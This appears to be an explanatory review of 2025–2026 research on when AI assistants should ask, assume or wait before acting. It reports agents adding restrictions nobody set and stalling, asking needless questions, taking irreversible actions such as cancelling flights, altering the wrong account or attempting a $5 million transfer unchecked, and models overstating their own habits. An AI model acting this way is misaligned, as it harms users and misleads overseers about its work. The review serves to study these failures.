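Adding the passages raised average accuracy from 54 to 67 per cent on clear questions and from 46 to 55 per cent on ambiguous ones. Models also asked clarifying questions less often. On ambiguous questions, Claude Haiku's rate fell from 4.9 to 2.4 per cent and Claude Sonnet's from 2.3 to 0.3. Recognition of ambiguous questions improved for Claude Sonnet but dropped from 80.3 to 62.4 per cent for GPT-4o, even though passages about three films called *Annie*, for instance, ought to make the ambiguity easier to see. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the presence of a passage as a sign that the question has an answer.

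The answering task told models to answer directly, which discourages questions. A fairer test would let the model ask questions and reward it when asking helps. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), a simulated user holds back details until the model asks about them, and a model that answers a vague request at once loses marks for what it failed to cover. Some requests are complete, so answering at once is sometimes right. The ten models that Su and Cardie tested date from 2025 or earlier, so their rates may not hold for assistants in late 2026.

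### What people ask about

People also let many ambiguities pass without asking for clarification. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 typed conversations from a building game set in Minecraft, a virtual world made of blocks. An architect, who can see the target structure but can't build, gives instructions to a builder, who follows them.

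The researchers found 40 phrases, such as "that" or "the red end", that could refer to more than one thing. Only one was even close to being the subject of a later clarifying question. Builders usually went ahead, then checked with a question such as "like that?" They did ask when the task was unclear, for example about the colour or direction of new blocks, and sometimes guessed at the plan ("are we repeating the structure?").

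Language models given the same conversations asked more than the human builders did about what words referred to. Sixteen of the 40 phrases referred to something in the virtual world. Llama 3.3 asked a relevant question about five of these, while the human builders asked about none. Models could also ask sensible questions about direction and colour, but they never built something and then checked it, as the human builders did.

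People's habit of going ahead without asking was reasonable when a misplaced block was easy to remove, but it could lead to a lot of rework. One builder, told to do "the same thing on the other side", guessed wrong and had to make extensive changes. A model given the same instruction asked which plane to mirror the blocks across. The comparison favours the models, because they were instructed to ask a question whenever the architect might be unclear. The models were also small or old, and a single person judged which of their questions were relevant.

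### Acting before reading

An agent can often find missing information itself by opening a file or checking a record. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 failed runs by an agent based on GPT-5-mini, half from a set of everyday apps (AppWorld) and half from simulated household tasks (ALFWorld). For actions that changed something, such as placing an order, the study checked whether the agent had the information it needed.

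| Failed runs | Never obtained the information | Had it but overlooked it | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| ALFWorld | 8 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

In one AppWorld failure, the agent had to delete a payment card from all of a user's apps. It deleted the card from one app and never looked in the others. It could have checked them itself without asking the user. The samples are small and contain only failures, so they show how these agents failed but not how often.

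The researchers then added a second agent that pauses the first before any action that would change something. The second agent points out relevant facts already on record, looks up missing ones without altering anything, and approves or rejects the action. On the harder AppWorld tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate rose from 42.0 to 62.6 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 73.4 to 84.2 per cent. Having GPT-5-mini reconsider its own actions without new evidence lowered its success rate slightly, to 40.1 per cent. Timing also mattered. On the easier tasks, an instruction to survey the apps at the start reduced success from 63.7 to 61.9 per cent, while an instruction to inspect actual content before acting raised it to 69.6 per cent.

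### When the records contradict the user

Users also make false assumptions. Someone who writes "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes that there is only one. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, hold that before the user loses the chance to object, an agent should confirm each such assumption, have the user settle it, or tell the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. In practice, the agent should look it up when a lookup can settle the matter, and otherwise ask the user.

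One study tested 36 earlier agents and three recent models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) on 16 requests of this kind, varying what the search tool returned. If the search returns two matching reservations, the agent should ask the user before cancelling either.

| What exists and what the search shows | Earlier agents acted | Recent models acted |
|---|---|---|
| One reservation, shown | 80% | 96–100% |
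| Two, only one shown | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two, one shown with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two, one shown with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two, both shown | 20% | 0% |

Many earlier agents saw the count of two and cancelled the visible reservation anyway. The recent models always opened the second record and then held off cancelling. This is an improvement, but it depends on the tool giving some sign that a second record exists. When the tool showed one match and nothing else, the recent models acted almost as if only one existed. No agent could do better without asking every time, because the tool's output is the same whether or not there is a second reservation.

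The researchers also had users state a false belief. In one request, a user asks the agent to delete a folder and says it is empty, but the record shows one item inside. This remark made earlier agents more careful. The 27 agents that reliably acted when the claim was true acted 28 per cent of the time when the count contradicted it. When the user said nothing about the contents, and so might have wanted the folder deleted anyway, they acted 67 per cent of the time. Adding "There is only one flight reservation" when the count was two had the opposite effect, raising the rate from 65 to 78 per cent among 18 agents. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these agents checked claims about the record in hand but trusted claims about any other record. The recent models never acted on a false claim that a record was empty.

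A similar problem can do serious harm in customer service. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the lookup tool returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations, and the two recent models tested did so in about a fifth. A tool that required a street address before showing any account prevented this entirely, and agents completed as many tasks as they did without the second customer. This result assumes that the customer knows the address and gives it truthfully.

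### Signs inside the model

A model that answers too soon might still contain an internal signal that information is missing. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in six open-weight models. They recorded the numbers inside the network just before each model replied, and used them to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell answerable from unanswerable questions. A probe's score is how often it rates a random unanswerable question as more likely to be unanswerable than a random answerable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

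Probes averaged 0.94 to 0.98 on questions from the collection they were trained on. Probes trained on one set of maths problems with missing information also worked on another set (0.77 to 0.97), as did probes for passages that lacked the answer (0.77 to 0.90). It remains unclear whether models have a distinct representation of questions that nobody can answer, because the test questions of that kind had a distinctive style, and a classifier that saw only the words identified them with a score of 0.94.

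*Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) traces a signal of ambiguity to a small number of the network's units. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) found that internal activity changed when context settled which sense of an ambiguous word was meant, but not when context made a general word more specific. This result fits the distinction between ambiguity and incompleteness, although the experiment used invented words and did not test requests with missing facts.

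Conversations were harder for the probes. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which a user reveals one requirement per message. Probes trained on single questions classified the information as complete one or two messages too early in 74 to 98 per cent of conversations. Training on conversations improved the probes greatly, but they still did no better than a classifier given only the user's words, so they may have detected little beyond the wording.

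The researchers then used a probe trained on conversations to decide when a model should stop and ask. Between 74 and 88 per cent of these interruptions came when information was missing, compared with 54 to 58 per cent of random interruptions. Yet the models did not reliably complete more tasks than when they answered as usual. Even perfect timing would have raised the success rate by at most 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the remaining failures came after the user had replied, when the models made poor use of the answer.

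## Deciding whether to ask, assume or wait

An assistant that notices a gap in a request has to decide whether to ask about it. Questions take up the user's time and delay the work, and the answer may not change what the assistant does. Someone who wants a soup recipe would rather have one for four people than a question about how many are coming, because the quantities are easy to double. Going ahead without asking is therefore a failure of judgement only when the question would have been worth the user's time and the delay.

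### What a question is worth

According to decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, an assistant should ask a question if the value of the information outweighs the burden of asking. That value is the expected value of choosing after hearing the answer, minus the expected value of the best choice available now. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz applied this kind of reasoning to everyday software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His main example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and decided whether to start scheduling a meeting, ask first or do nothing.

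Suppose a manager tells an assistant with access to her email, "Finalise the report." She may want it to save the final version or to send it to the board. The ambiguous verb comes from a test in *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), but the scores below are invented. A right guess earns 10 points. Saving when she meant "send" loses 2, because the report goes out late. Sending when she meant "save" loses 50, because the board now has a report that she wanted to read once more.

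If the assistant thinks there is a 0.7 chance that she meant "save", saving at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4. Sending at once has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 50 = −32, so saving is the better guess. If she told the assistant which she meant, the value would be 10 either way, which is 3.6 more than saving at once. If interrupting her reduces the value by 1, the assistant should ask. At a probability of 0.95, saving at once has an expected value of 9.4 and her answer would add only 0.6, so the assistant should save the report without asking.

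However, being 95 per cent sure is not always enough. If the assistant is 95 per cent sure that she meant "send", its best guess is to send the report, which has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7. Her answer is now worth 3, so the assistant should ask, even though it is as confident as before. With these numbers, to act without asking, it needs to be about 92 per cent sure for saving but more than 98 per cent sure for sending.

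The assistant can also save the report and write, "I've saved the final version and haven't sent it to anyone." This is a flagged assumption, a guess that the assistant states openly so the user can correct it. Suppose that having to read the note lowers the outcome's value to her by 0.2, and that a prompt correction makes the outcome worth 8 when she meant "send".

| | Expected value if "save" has probability 0.7 | If it has probability 0.95 |
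|---|---|---|
| Send without asking | −32.0 | −47.0 |
| Save and say nothing | 6.4 | 9.4 |
| Ask first | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Save and flag the assumption | 9.2 | 9.7 |

Flagging the assumption now beats asking in both cases. It raises the value of acting at once from 6.4 to 9.2, which cuts the value of a question from 3.6 to 0.8. But this works only if she sees the note in time. If there is a 50% chance that she reads it after the board has met, the expected value at a probability of 0.7 drops to 7.7, and asking is better again. Telling her "I've sent it to the board" would be little use, because she can't take the report back.

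The rule can mislead an assistant that considers one question at a time. Suppose a stairlift for the father is worth buying only if there is at least a 70 per cent chance that it will be of use. He must need it and the landlord must consent, and each of these is 60 per cent likely, independently of the other. The chance of both is 36 per cent. A yes to either question raises it to 60 per cent, which is still too low. Two yeses would justify buying, but an assistant that values each question separately would ask neither, because neither answer alone would change the decision.

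The calculation also depends on the assistant's own estimates, so an assistant that is wrongly certain that "finalise" means "send" will see no value in asking. A chatbot doesn't need to write out these sums before replying, but its decision should take into account how likely each reading is, how bad each mistake would be, and how easily the user can correct it.

### Stated and unstated assumptions

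Models differ in how they handle missing information even when the request is the same. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHABIT*, gave 18 models 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or choosing a product, and ran each task three times. GPT-5.6 Sol played the user and had private details that it could reveal when the model asked. Another model, acting as judge, looked for the first missing fact that could change the result and put the model's response to it into one of five classes:

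- The model asks and waits for the reply.
- It gives an answer and asks at the same time.
- It goes ahead and states its assumption.
- It goes ahead and treats its guess as an established fact.
- It leaves out the part that depends on the missing fact, without explanation.

The larger GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen and Google models more often made assumptions without asking the user or saying so. Song and colleagues give the example of a traveller who relies on public transport, books a room based on a travel plan, and then discovers that the plan assumes a car. When a user's requirements couldn't all be met, the larger GPT and Claude models generally explained the conflict and offered an alternative. Qwen models, and especially Google's, more often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear.

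Across 14 of the models, flagging accounted for an average of 35.5 per cent of the responses to missing information. The labels are somewhat uncertain. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 83.5 per cent of the labels that had a majority, but any two annotators agreed only about 63 per cent of the time.

These classes describe habits and don't show which response was best. When a parent asked how to limit a child's tablet use automatically, a Claude model asked which device the child had, while a GPT model gave instructions for several. Covering several devices gives the parent a little more to read but saves a round of questions, so either reply could be reasonable. A reply that gave instructions for one device without saying they applied only to that device would be harder to defend.

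Asking a model about its habits is a poor way to learn them. In 91.4 per cent of their responses to a questionnaire, models chose the option that they usually ask the user questions both before and after giving a first answer, but they did so in 15.9 per cent of the tasks. They also claimed to flag assumptions in 62.1 per cent of their responses, compared with the 35.5 per cent observed.

A short instruction can change how often a model asks questions. Song and colleagues told two of Google's Gemma 4 models to ask a focused question before their first answer and another after it. The share of conversations with questions at both points rose from 6.3 to 52.7 per cent for the larger model and from 6.1 to 61.6 per cent for the smaller. The researchers didn't measure whether the extra questions were useful, and they didn't test an instruction to flag assumptions. The only instruction they tested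 about missing information was to leave out the affected part silently. The larger model did this somewhat more often than before (11.6 per cent, up from 1.6), but the smaller did not.

Fine-tuning, meaning further training on chosen examples, had little effect. The researchers trained the smaller Gemma model on conversations by Claude Opus 5, whose habits differed most from its own. On a scale where 1 means identical habits, the two models' similarity was 0.604 before training, 0.601 after Gemma learned to imitate Claude's replies, and 0.607 after a method that taught it to prefer those replies to its own. Both trained versions handled missing information less like Claude than the original did, though the differences could be due to chance. The training was light, using 258 of Claude's conversations and adjusting a small set of added connections, so the result does not show that such habits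 are hard to change in general.

### Acting too soon and asking too much

Liu and colleagues tested for both kinds of mistake with 263 pairs of tasks for agents in simulated environments such as email accounts and booking systems. In one version of each task, the agent has everything it needs and should act. The other version has one change, such as a missing detail, a vague verb or a contradiction, and the agent should ask or decline. An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or never acts scores zero, and one that guesses at random has an expected score of at most 25 per cent.

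Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tied for first place among the 17 models, at just over 59 per cent. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6 per cent of the tasks that called for action, but only 59.1 per cent of those that called for holding back.

The researchers' case studies include five tasks with vague or contradictory instructions. "Finalise" could mean save or send, "reconcile" could mean write a report or place orders, and "clear" could mean anything from archiving an item to deleting it. No model pointed out the ambiguity in any of the five. Claude Opus 4.7 took "finalise" to mean save, which Liu and colleagues call safety by luck because the model didn't mention the other reading. That label may be too harsh, because under the rule, an assistant that can't ask should save, and a model could choose to save for that reason without saying so. But the user would still have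 needed to be told that the report hadn't been sent.

Other silent choices are harder to excuse. When a request for World Bank data didn't give a year, Gemini 3 Flash picked 2020 without comment. In another task, it received the garbled instruction to find "the email from about Noah Patel's birth details". Several emails might have fitted, but it forwarded one and saved an entry in a medical chart without asking which email the user meant.

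Asking matters most when a mistake would be serious, yet three models tried to transfer $5 million from a personal bank account without checking with the user. The transfer failed only because the account held $4,825.33. More generally, when models should have asked or declined, they did so about as often on tasks that would change something (63.0 per cent) as on tasks that only called for a report (62.0 per cent). This is a rough test of whether models take more care when more is at stake, since some changes, such as saving a file, are harmless and some wrong reports do harm.

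Models also asked needless questions. One customer-service request specified the order completely, but Claude Opus 4.7 asked for the customer's account ID, which it didn't need. It held back on 18.8 per cent of the tasks where it should have acted. The same model also acted too hastily when told to "clear each one up" for three items. It cleared one user's history before establishing what the phrase meant, and asked about the other two only because it couldn't find them.

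Telling a model to be careful can correct one mistake but cause the other. The researchers tried a permissive instruction, which allowed the agent to ask or decline if something important was unclear, and a strict one, which required it to check for problems and never guess.

| Model | Added instruction | Acted correctly when it should | Held back when it should | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
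| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 91.7% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| | Permissive | 86.8% | 65.5% | 55.6% |
| | Strict | 84.7% | 75.1% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 86.9% | 43.0% | 36.9% |
| | Permissive | 80.5% | 58.4% | 47.8% |
| | Strict | 87.6% | 67.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 76.1% | 79.0% | 59.1% |
| | Permissive | 65.9% | 87.7% | 55.5% |
| | Strict | 56.4% | 92.9% | 51.2% |

The instructions helped the two models that had been too eager to act. They made Claude Opus 4.7 worse, because it was already fairly cautious and began to hold back on tasks it should have done.

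Signal detection theory can separate an agent's caution from its ability to tell the two kinds of task apart. Let H be how often the agent holds back when it should, and F how often it holds back when it should act. The measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. An agent with H = 84 per cent and F = 16 per cent has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2. One with H = 50 per cent and F = 2.3 per cent has a d′ of about 0 − (−2) = 2. They discriminate equally well, but the latter is much readier to act.

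The strict instruction raised d′ from 1.49 to 1.90 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 1.32 to 1.80 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so these models became more discriminating as well as more cautious. For Claude Opus 4.7, d′ rose only from 1.73 to 1.77, so that model became more cautious but hardly more discriminating. The researchers wrote the strict instruction knowing what kinds of problem the test contained, and a developer without that knowledge might gain less from it.

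The scoring has two drawbacks as a test of when to ask. It gives a refusal the same credit as a question, so the results don't show how often agents asked, which would let the work continue. It also fails an agent that states its assumption and goes ahead with the action, even when the action is easy to undo and doing so would have served the user best.

### Questions that come too late

The timing of a question can matter as much as the decision to ask it. In one of the tests by Liu and colleagues, seven models cancelled a user's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The question was sensible, but it came after the user had lost the flight.

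A question can also come too late within a single reply. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT-5.5 first advised the user to sit or lie down, not to drive and to sip water. It then listed more than a dozen signs that call for emergency care, and after those some common causes. It asked only at the end whether the user felt faint or the room was spinning, whether they had eaten and drunk that day, whether they had symptoms such as chest tightness or slurred speech, and whether they could walk steadily.

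The answers could change the advice. Weakness on one side of the body would call for an ambulance, while a skipped meal and a quick recovery might call for only rest and food. Hua and colleagues therefore think the right response to this message is a question with brief safety precautions. A dizzy person may stop reading before reaching the question.

The long reply's warning to call an ambulance if certain symptoms appear is useful even to someone who never answers, whereas a question alone would not help that person. The main problem is the order. In a short paragraph, the model could tell the user to sit down, name the few most urgent danger signs and ask its questions, leaving the common causes for later.

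Hua and colleagues built 500 cases to measure how often models ask at the right time, using records of medical conversations, consultations and clinicians' follow-up questions. GPT-5.5 rewrote each case as one to three successive messages from a patient. A doctoral candidate in public health checked the cases flagged by an automated review, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgement. In one case, the patient first describes abdominal pain and frequent urination. The second message, which warrants urgent care, adds that a clinic found blood in the urine and that the patient nearly faints on standing up.

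At each stage, one of four actions is right: ask for more information, recommend self-care or monitoring, recommend a non-urgent appointment, or recommend urgent care. The researchers gave 11 models the patient's words so far, let them reply freely, and used GPT-5.5 to classify each reply by the action it communicated. They repeated the test with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The results cover 269 stages from 123 cases.

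| | Patient's words only | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Right action overall, lowest to highest model | 32.7–52.0% | 46.1–63.9% |
| Asked when asking was right | 19.0% | 33.5% |
| Recommended self-care or monitoring when that was right | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| Recommended a non-urgent appointment when that was right | 47.8% | 73.4% |
| Recommended urgent care when that was right | 72.9% | 75.8% |

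Asking was the right action at 74 stages, which gives 814 replies across the 11 models. Even with the instruction, the models asked in only 33.5 per cent of those replies. In 338 replies (41.5 per cent), they recommended a non-urgent appointment instead.

Models also asked when they already had enough information. Without the instruction, on average only 33.7 per cent of the replies whose main action was to ask came at a stage where asking was right. The instruction raised this to 71.7 per cent, but the models still missed most of the occasions for asking. The wording may have contributed to these misses, since an instruction to be action-oriented could discourage questions, and the researchers didn't tell the models that asking was an option.

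The models did better once they had all the information. On the publicly released half of the test, models given the instruction averaged 58.4 per cent accuracy across all stages and 73.9 per cent at the final stage of each case. The mix of correct actions also changes between early and late stages, so the extra information may not explain the whole difference. The models chose correctly at every stage in only 34.9 per cent of cases.

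The models made mistakes in both directions, as ChatGPT Health did, but differed in which kind they made more often. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8 per cent of the cases that needed urgent care, the lowest rate of any model, but it recommended professional care at 56.9 per cent of the stages where the right action was to ask or to suggest self-care. Gemini Pro did this at 14.6 per cent of such stages, but failed to recommend professional care at 63.7 per cent of the stages that called for it.

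An unnecessary appointment is usually a smaller mistake than a missed emergency. Some of the premature recommendations might be reasonable under the value-of-information rule, if most of the likely answers would have led to an appointment anyway. The test doesn't weigh how serious each mistake would be, so the 33.5 per cent shows how rarely models asked when the researchers thought they should, but not how much harm followed.

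Sorting replies into four actions also introduces some error, especially when a reply mixes advice with questions. Two human reviewers checked 120 replies and agreed with GPT-5.5's labels 95 and 85 per cent of the time. The researchers also limited replies to about 225 words, which may have affected 14.3 per cent of the replies to the patient's words alone and 4.0 per cent of those with the instruction. This limit would penalise a model that left its questions until last, so the 19.0 per cent figure may be too low. The limit probably had less effect on the 33.5 per cent figure.

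### Waiting instead of asking

An agent can avoid a hasty action and still fail by doing nothing. Liu and colleagues found that in 17.8 per cent of tasks where agents should have held back, the agents did so without asking, refusing or explaining the problem. Kimi K2.5 did this in 37.6 per cent of such tasks. This causes no immediate harm, but the user may believe that the work is under way.

Over weeks, waiting can do as much harm as a wrong action. In *OptionWorld*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six systems as personal assistants in eight simulated lives, each lasting 60 days and containing 24 problems to discover and deal with. In one, an insurer reports that a premium is unpaid although the bank has issued a receipt. The assistant has to notice the conflict, use its permission to contact both parties, and complete an action that the user has approved by day 37. Each system went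 through every simulated life three times.

Success rates ranged from 23.6 per cent for Grok to 61.6 per cent for Astra, though Astra ran in different software from the other five. In 49.5 per cent of the 2,096 failures, the agent had obtained all the main facts before the deadline. Grok reached a well-supported judgement in time on 289 problems, but on 128 of them it took no step that met the requirements.

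An agent can sometimes act while a question remains open. In one case, Astra and DeepSeek both noticed that two records gave conflicting requirements for someone's weekly availability. DeepSeek noted the discrepancy and waited for the person responsible for the records to become available. Astra got permission and submitted a correction request that protected the user's position and kept their options open. Astra did not claim to know which requirement was correct, and left the person responsible for the records to sort out the facts.

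Some agents waited because of rules that nobody had given them. Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of 1,936 failures and attributed 18.9 per cent of them to restrictions that the agents had imposed on themselves. After one agent's request was rejected, it saved a note that it must wait for another record. The rejection had set no such condition, but the agent was still waiting days later. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave agents a note that wrongly forbade contact with someone. Once the researchers corrected the note, the agents resumed the enquiries they were allowed to make and still respected genuine bans.

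Asking also requires following up. In one of the simulated lives, Fable followed up on an unanswered request for authorisation and completed a claim for a care allowance, while Qwen stalled after its requests were rejected. Qwen did better on a discrepancy in childcare funding. It asked for clarification of a partial reply and then acted, while Fable waited for another record before asking anything.

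When agents understood a problem in time, they resolved 90.7 per cent of cases where an expected event hadn't happened, but only 60.2 per cent of cases that involved combining facts from different days. Agents could pursue the first type by asking the responsible institution, while the second required confirmation and then a further action. Agents seem to have less trouble making a request than acting on the reply.

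An agent that handled a problem well in one run did not always do so in another. DeepSeek noticed the same conflict in a pension record in all three runs. In two of them it took a reversible step to protect the user's recorded years of service, but in the third it waited for another record and never acted.

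## How training shapes these failures, and what reduces them

In the AGENTHABIT study, light fine-tuning barely changed how a small Gemma model handled missing information, but other training can change such behaviour completely. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) built CRITIC-math, a collection of incomplete maths problems. They removed either the goal or a premise from ordinary problems, for example the speed from a problem about converting a bicycle's speed from feet per minute to inches per second. They then trained the base model Qwen3-8B on complete problems, on incomplete problems where the right response was to ask a question, or on both. Every test prompt invited the model to ask for information if it needed any.

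| Training problems | Asked when a premise was missing | Asked when the goal was missing | Asked about complete problems | Solved complete problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete only | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.3% |
| Incomplete only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Both | 78.4% | 94.9% | 4.1% | 73.4% |

All three versions started from the same base model, so the difference comes from the training examples. A model trained only on complete problems almost never asked questions, even when invited to. Adding incomplete problems to the training did not make the model worse at solving complete ones. The pattern was the same on a harder set of problems, except that the model trained on both kinds asked needless questions on 13.2 per cent of the complete ones.

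Companies seldom publish their training examples, but the developers of the open Tülu 3 models released a version from each stage of post-training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested these versions on questions that have no definite answer as posed. One question gives a dog's prednisone prescription as 5 mg per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. A model counted as abstaining if it asked for the missing fact, expressed uncertainty or otherwise gave no definite answer.

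Training on demonstrations and preference ratings made the Tülu models better at abstaining on most kinds of question. But on questions whose context lacked a necessary detail, abstention dropped sharply at the demonstration stage, perhaps because the demonstrations included few such questions. This explanation fits the CRITIC-math results, though Kirichenko and colleagues did not test it by adding more of these questions to the demonstrations.

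### Reasoning past the gap

The final stage of Tülu's training, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, reduced abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from. Abstention fell by an average of 24 per cent, even in maths and science, where training had improved the models' answers. Allowing one model to reason for longer made it more accurate but no more likely to abstain, and on one set of problems it abstained less. The models often expressed doubts in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer.

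This evidence comes from two pairs of models from 2025 or earlier, and varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The recent agents that held off cancelling a flight when the search returned two reservations show that a capable reasoning model can stop when it should.

CRITIC-math tested five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7. The models asked for information in about 25 per cent of cases when given only an incomplete problem, and in about 50 per cent when explicitly invited to ask. Between 85 and 100 per cent of their questions addressed the missing information, depending on the model and the type of problem.

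The researchers could read the reasoning of two of the models. When these models failed to ask about a missing premise, they had noted the need to ask in roughly a fifth of cases and tried to fill the gap themselves in about three quarters. When the goal was missing, they usually invented one. For example, one prompt contained only the instruction to solve the problem without a calculator. DeepSeek-R1 made up a triangle with coordinates and correctly calculated its area.

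*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models can partly recognise internally whether a problem is solvable, but fail to abstain when it isn't. Training a model on another model's reasoning may pass on this tendency to answer anyway. When Huang, Qin and colleagues trained Qwen on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as well as its replies, it solved more of the complete problems (80.8 per cent, up from 73.4) but asked about fewer missing premises (57.4 per cent, down from 78.4).

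### Marks for a lucky guess

One possible reason is the way training and tests mark answers. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, guessing is worth 0.3 on average and "I don't know" is worth nothing. If a wrong answer costs c points, guessing is worth

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × c

which stays positive until c reaches 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. With no penalty, guessing beats abstaining however small the chance of being right.

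*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that tests should penalise wrong answers enough to make guessing worthwhile only above a chosen level of confidence, t. The required penalty is t/(1 − t) points, which is 1 point for a threshold of 50 per cent and 9 points for 90 per cent. Of the ten widely used benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing invented facts. The paper proposes that existing benchmarks state a confidence threshold and the matching penalty in their instructions, but does not test how this would affect models.

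Penalising wrong answers would discourage bad guesses but wouldn't reward good questions. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a clarifying question would raise the chance of a right answer from 30 to 90 per cent but take up time worth 0.1 points to the user. In a conversation, asking is worth 0.8 points. A test that marks only the first reply gives the question 0, the same as "I don't know", so the test has to let the user answer the question in order to reward it.

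The paper also says its theory leaves out errors that depend on hidden context, such as answering about mobile phones when the user meant landlines. The theory therefore explains invented birthdays better than it explains the twelve alterations to the father's house. The arithmetic is certain, but this incentive's effect on any particular assistant depends on how its developers trained it. Abstention dropped at the end of Tülu's training, as we would expect from the argument.

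### Ratings of single replies

People who rate replies for training usually see the conversation so far and rank several possible next messages. A clarifying question may look incomplete beside a full answer, even if the answer assumes too much. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this is why assistants so often pick one reading of an ambiguous request.

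An example in *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) shows how training could discourage a model from asking questions. A user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gave code that also converted the text to lower case and deleted common words, which the user had not requested. Another reply first asked about the user's preferences. A language model used to judge helpfulness rated the code as more helpful, although it was wrong. When the researchers simulated the next few exchanges and scored the outcome, the reply that asked first scored much higher.

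That is a single case, and the judge was not a person. The Tülu results also suggest that ratings don't cause all of these failures, since abstention generally improved during the preference stage and its sharp drop on incomplete contexts came earlier.

### What pretraining leaves out

These failures may begin in pretraining. In *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) argue that learning to predict text teaches a model to continue what it is given, but not to notice missing information. In their example, a woman tells a triage service that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that it reached its worst within seconds, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. The model doesn't ask how quickly the headache peaked, and assigns her to routine follow-up.

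They also argue that no stage of training makes a model account for the fact that some errors have worse consequences than others. This is true of the usual scoring in pretraining, where the penalty for each word depends only on the probability the model gave it. The penalty for failing to predict "haemorrhage" is the same as for "handbag" if the model gave both words the same probability.

But pretraining text also includes consultations in which doctors ask how suddenly a headache began, and a model that predicts those well has learned something about when to ask. Base models also tend to be well calibrated, meaning that when they give an answer a 70 per cent chance of being right, it is right about 70 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that training on human ratings weakens this calibration. So pretraining may fail to provide a reason to ask, but some of the overconfidence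 seems to come from later training.

Sivanathan and colleagues do not test their explanation. They cite a study of 1,000 simulated headache consultations. Given a complete history, models recognised in 5.2 per cent of cases that they could not yet decide. Given only a fifth of the information, they did so in just 13.8 per cent. This is good evidence that the models took too little notice of missing information, but it can't show which stage of training was responsible.

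### Long lists

Ratings might also explain why assistants write long lists that give every item the same space, if raters mistake thoroughness for quality, but the evidence is thin. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that a model will drift towards detailed fabrications if a reward favours length and confidence over accuracy. That claim is about invented facts, and doesn't establish that raters prefer evenly weighted lists. The judge that preferred the overcomplicated code did so because the code seemed complete, which is more relevant, but that example doesn't show whether emphasis affects ratings.

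Even if raters were shown to prefer longer replies, that would explain only why the assistant suggested twelve alterations instead of four, not why it gave the intercom as much space as the shower. A direct test would be to show raters two replies that make the same points in the same number of words, one giving more space to the more important points and the other giving every point equal space, and ask which they prefer.

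### Scoring what happens next

If single-reply ratings are part of the problem, one remedy is to rate a reply by the final answer it leads to. Zhang and colleagues used factual questions to which different people expected different answers. For each question, a model produced six possible clarifying questions and one direct answer. A second model played each person and answered the clarifying questions, and the first model then gave its final answers. The researchers ranked the seven original replies by how many of the simulated people got the answer they expected, with ties going to the direct answer to discourage needless questions. They then trained the first model to prefer the higher-ranked replies.

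The table gives F1 scores for three small models. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds more of the expected answers and adds fewer wrong ones.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on examples only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, questions rated as single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
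| Always asks, questions rated by the final answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Asks or answers, replies rated by the final answer | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

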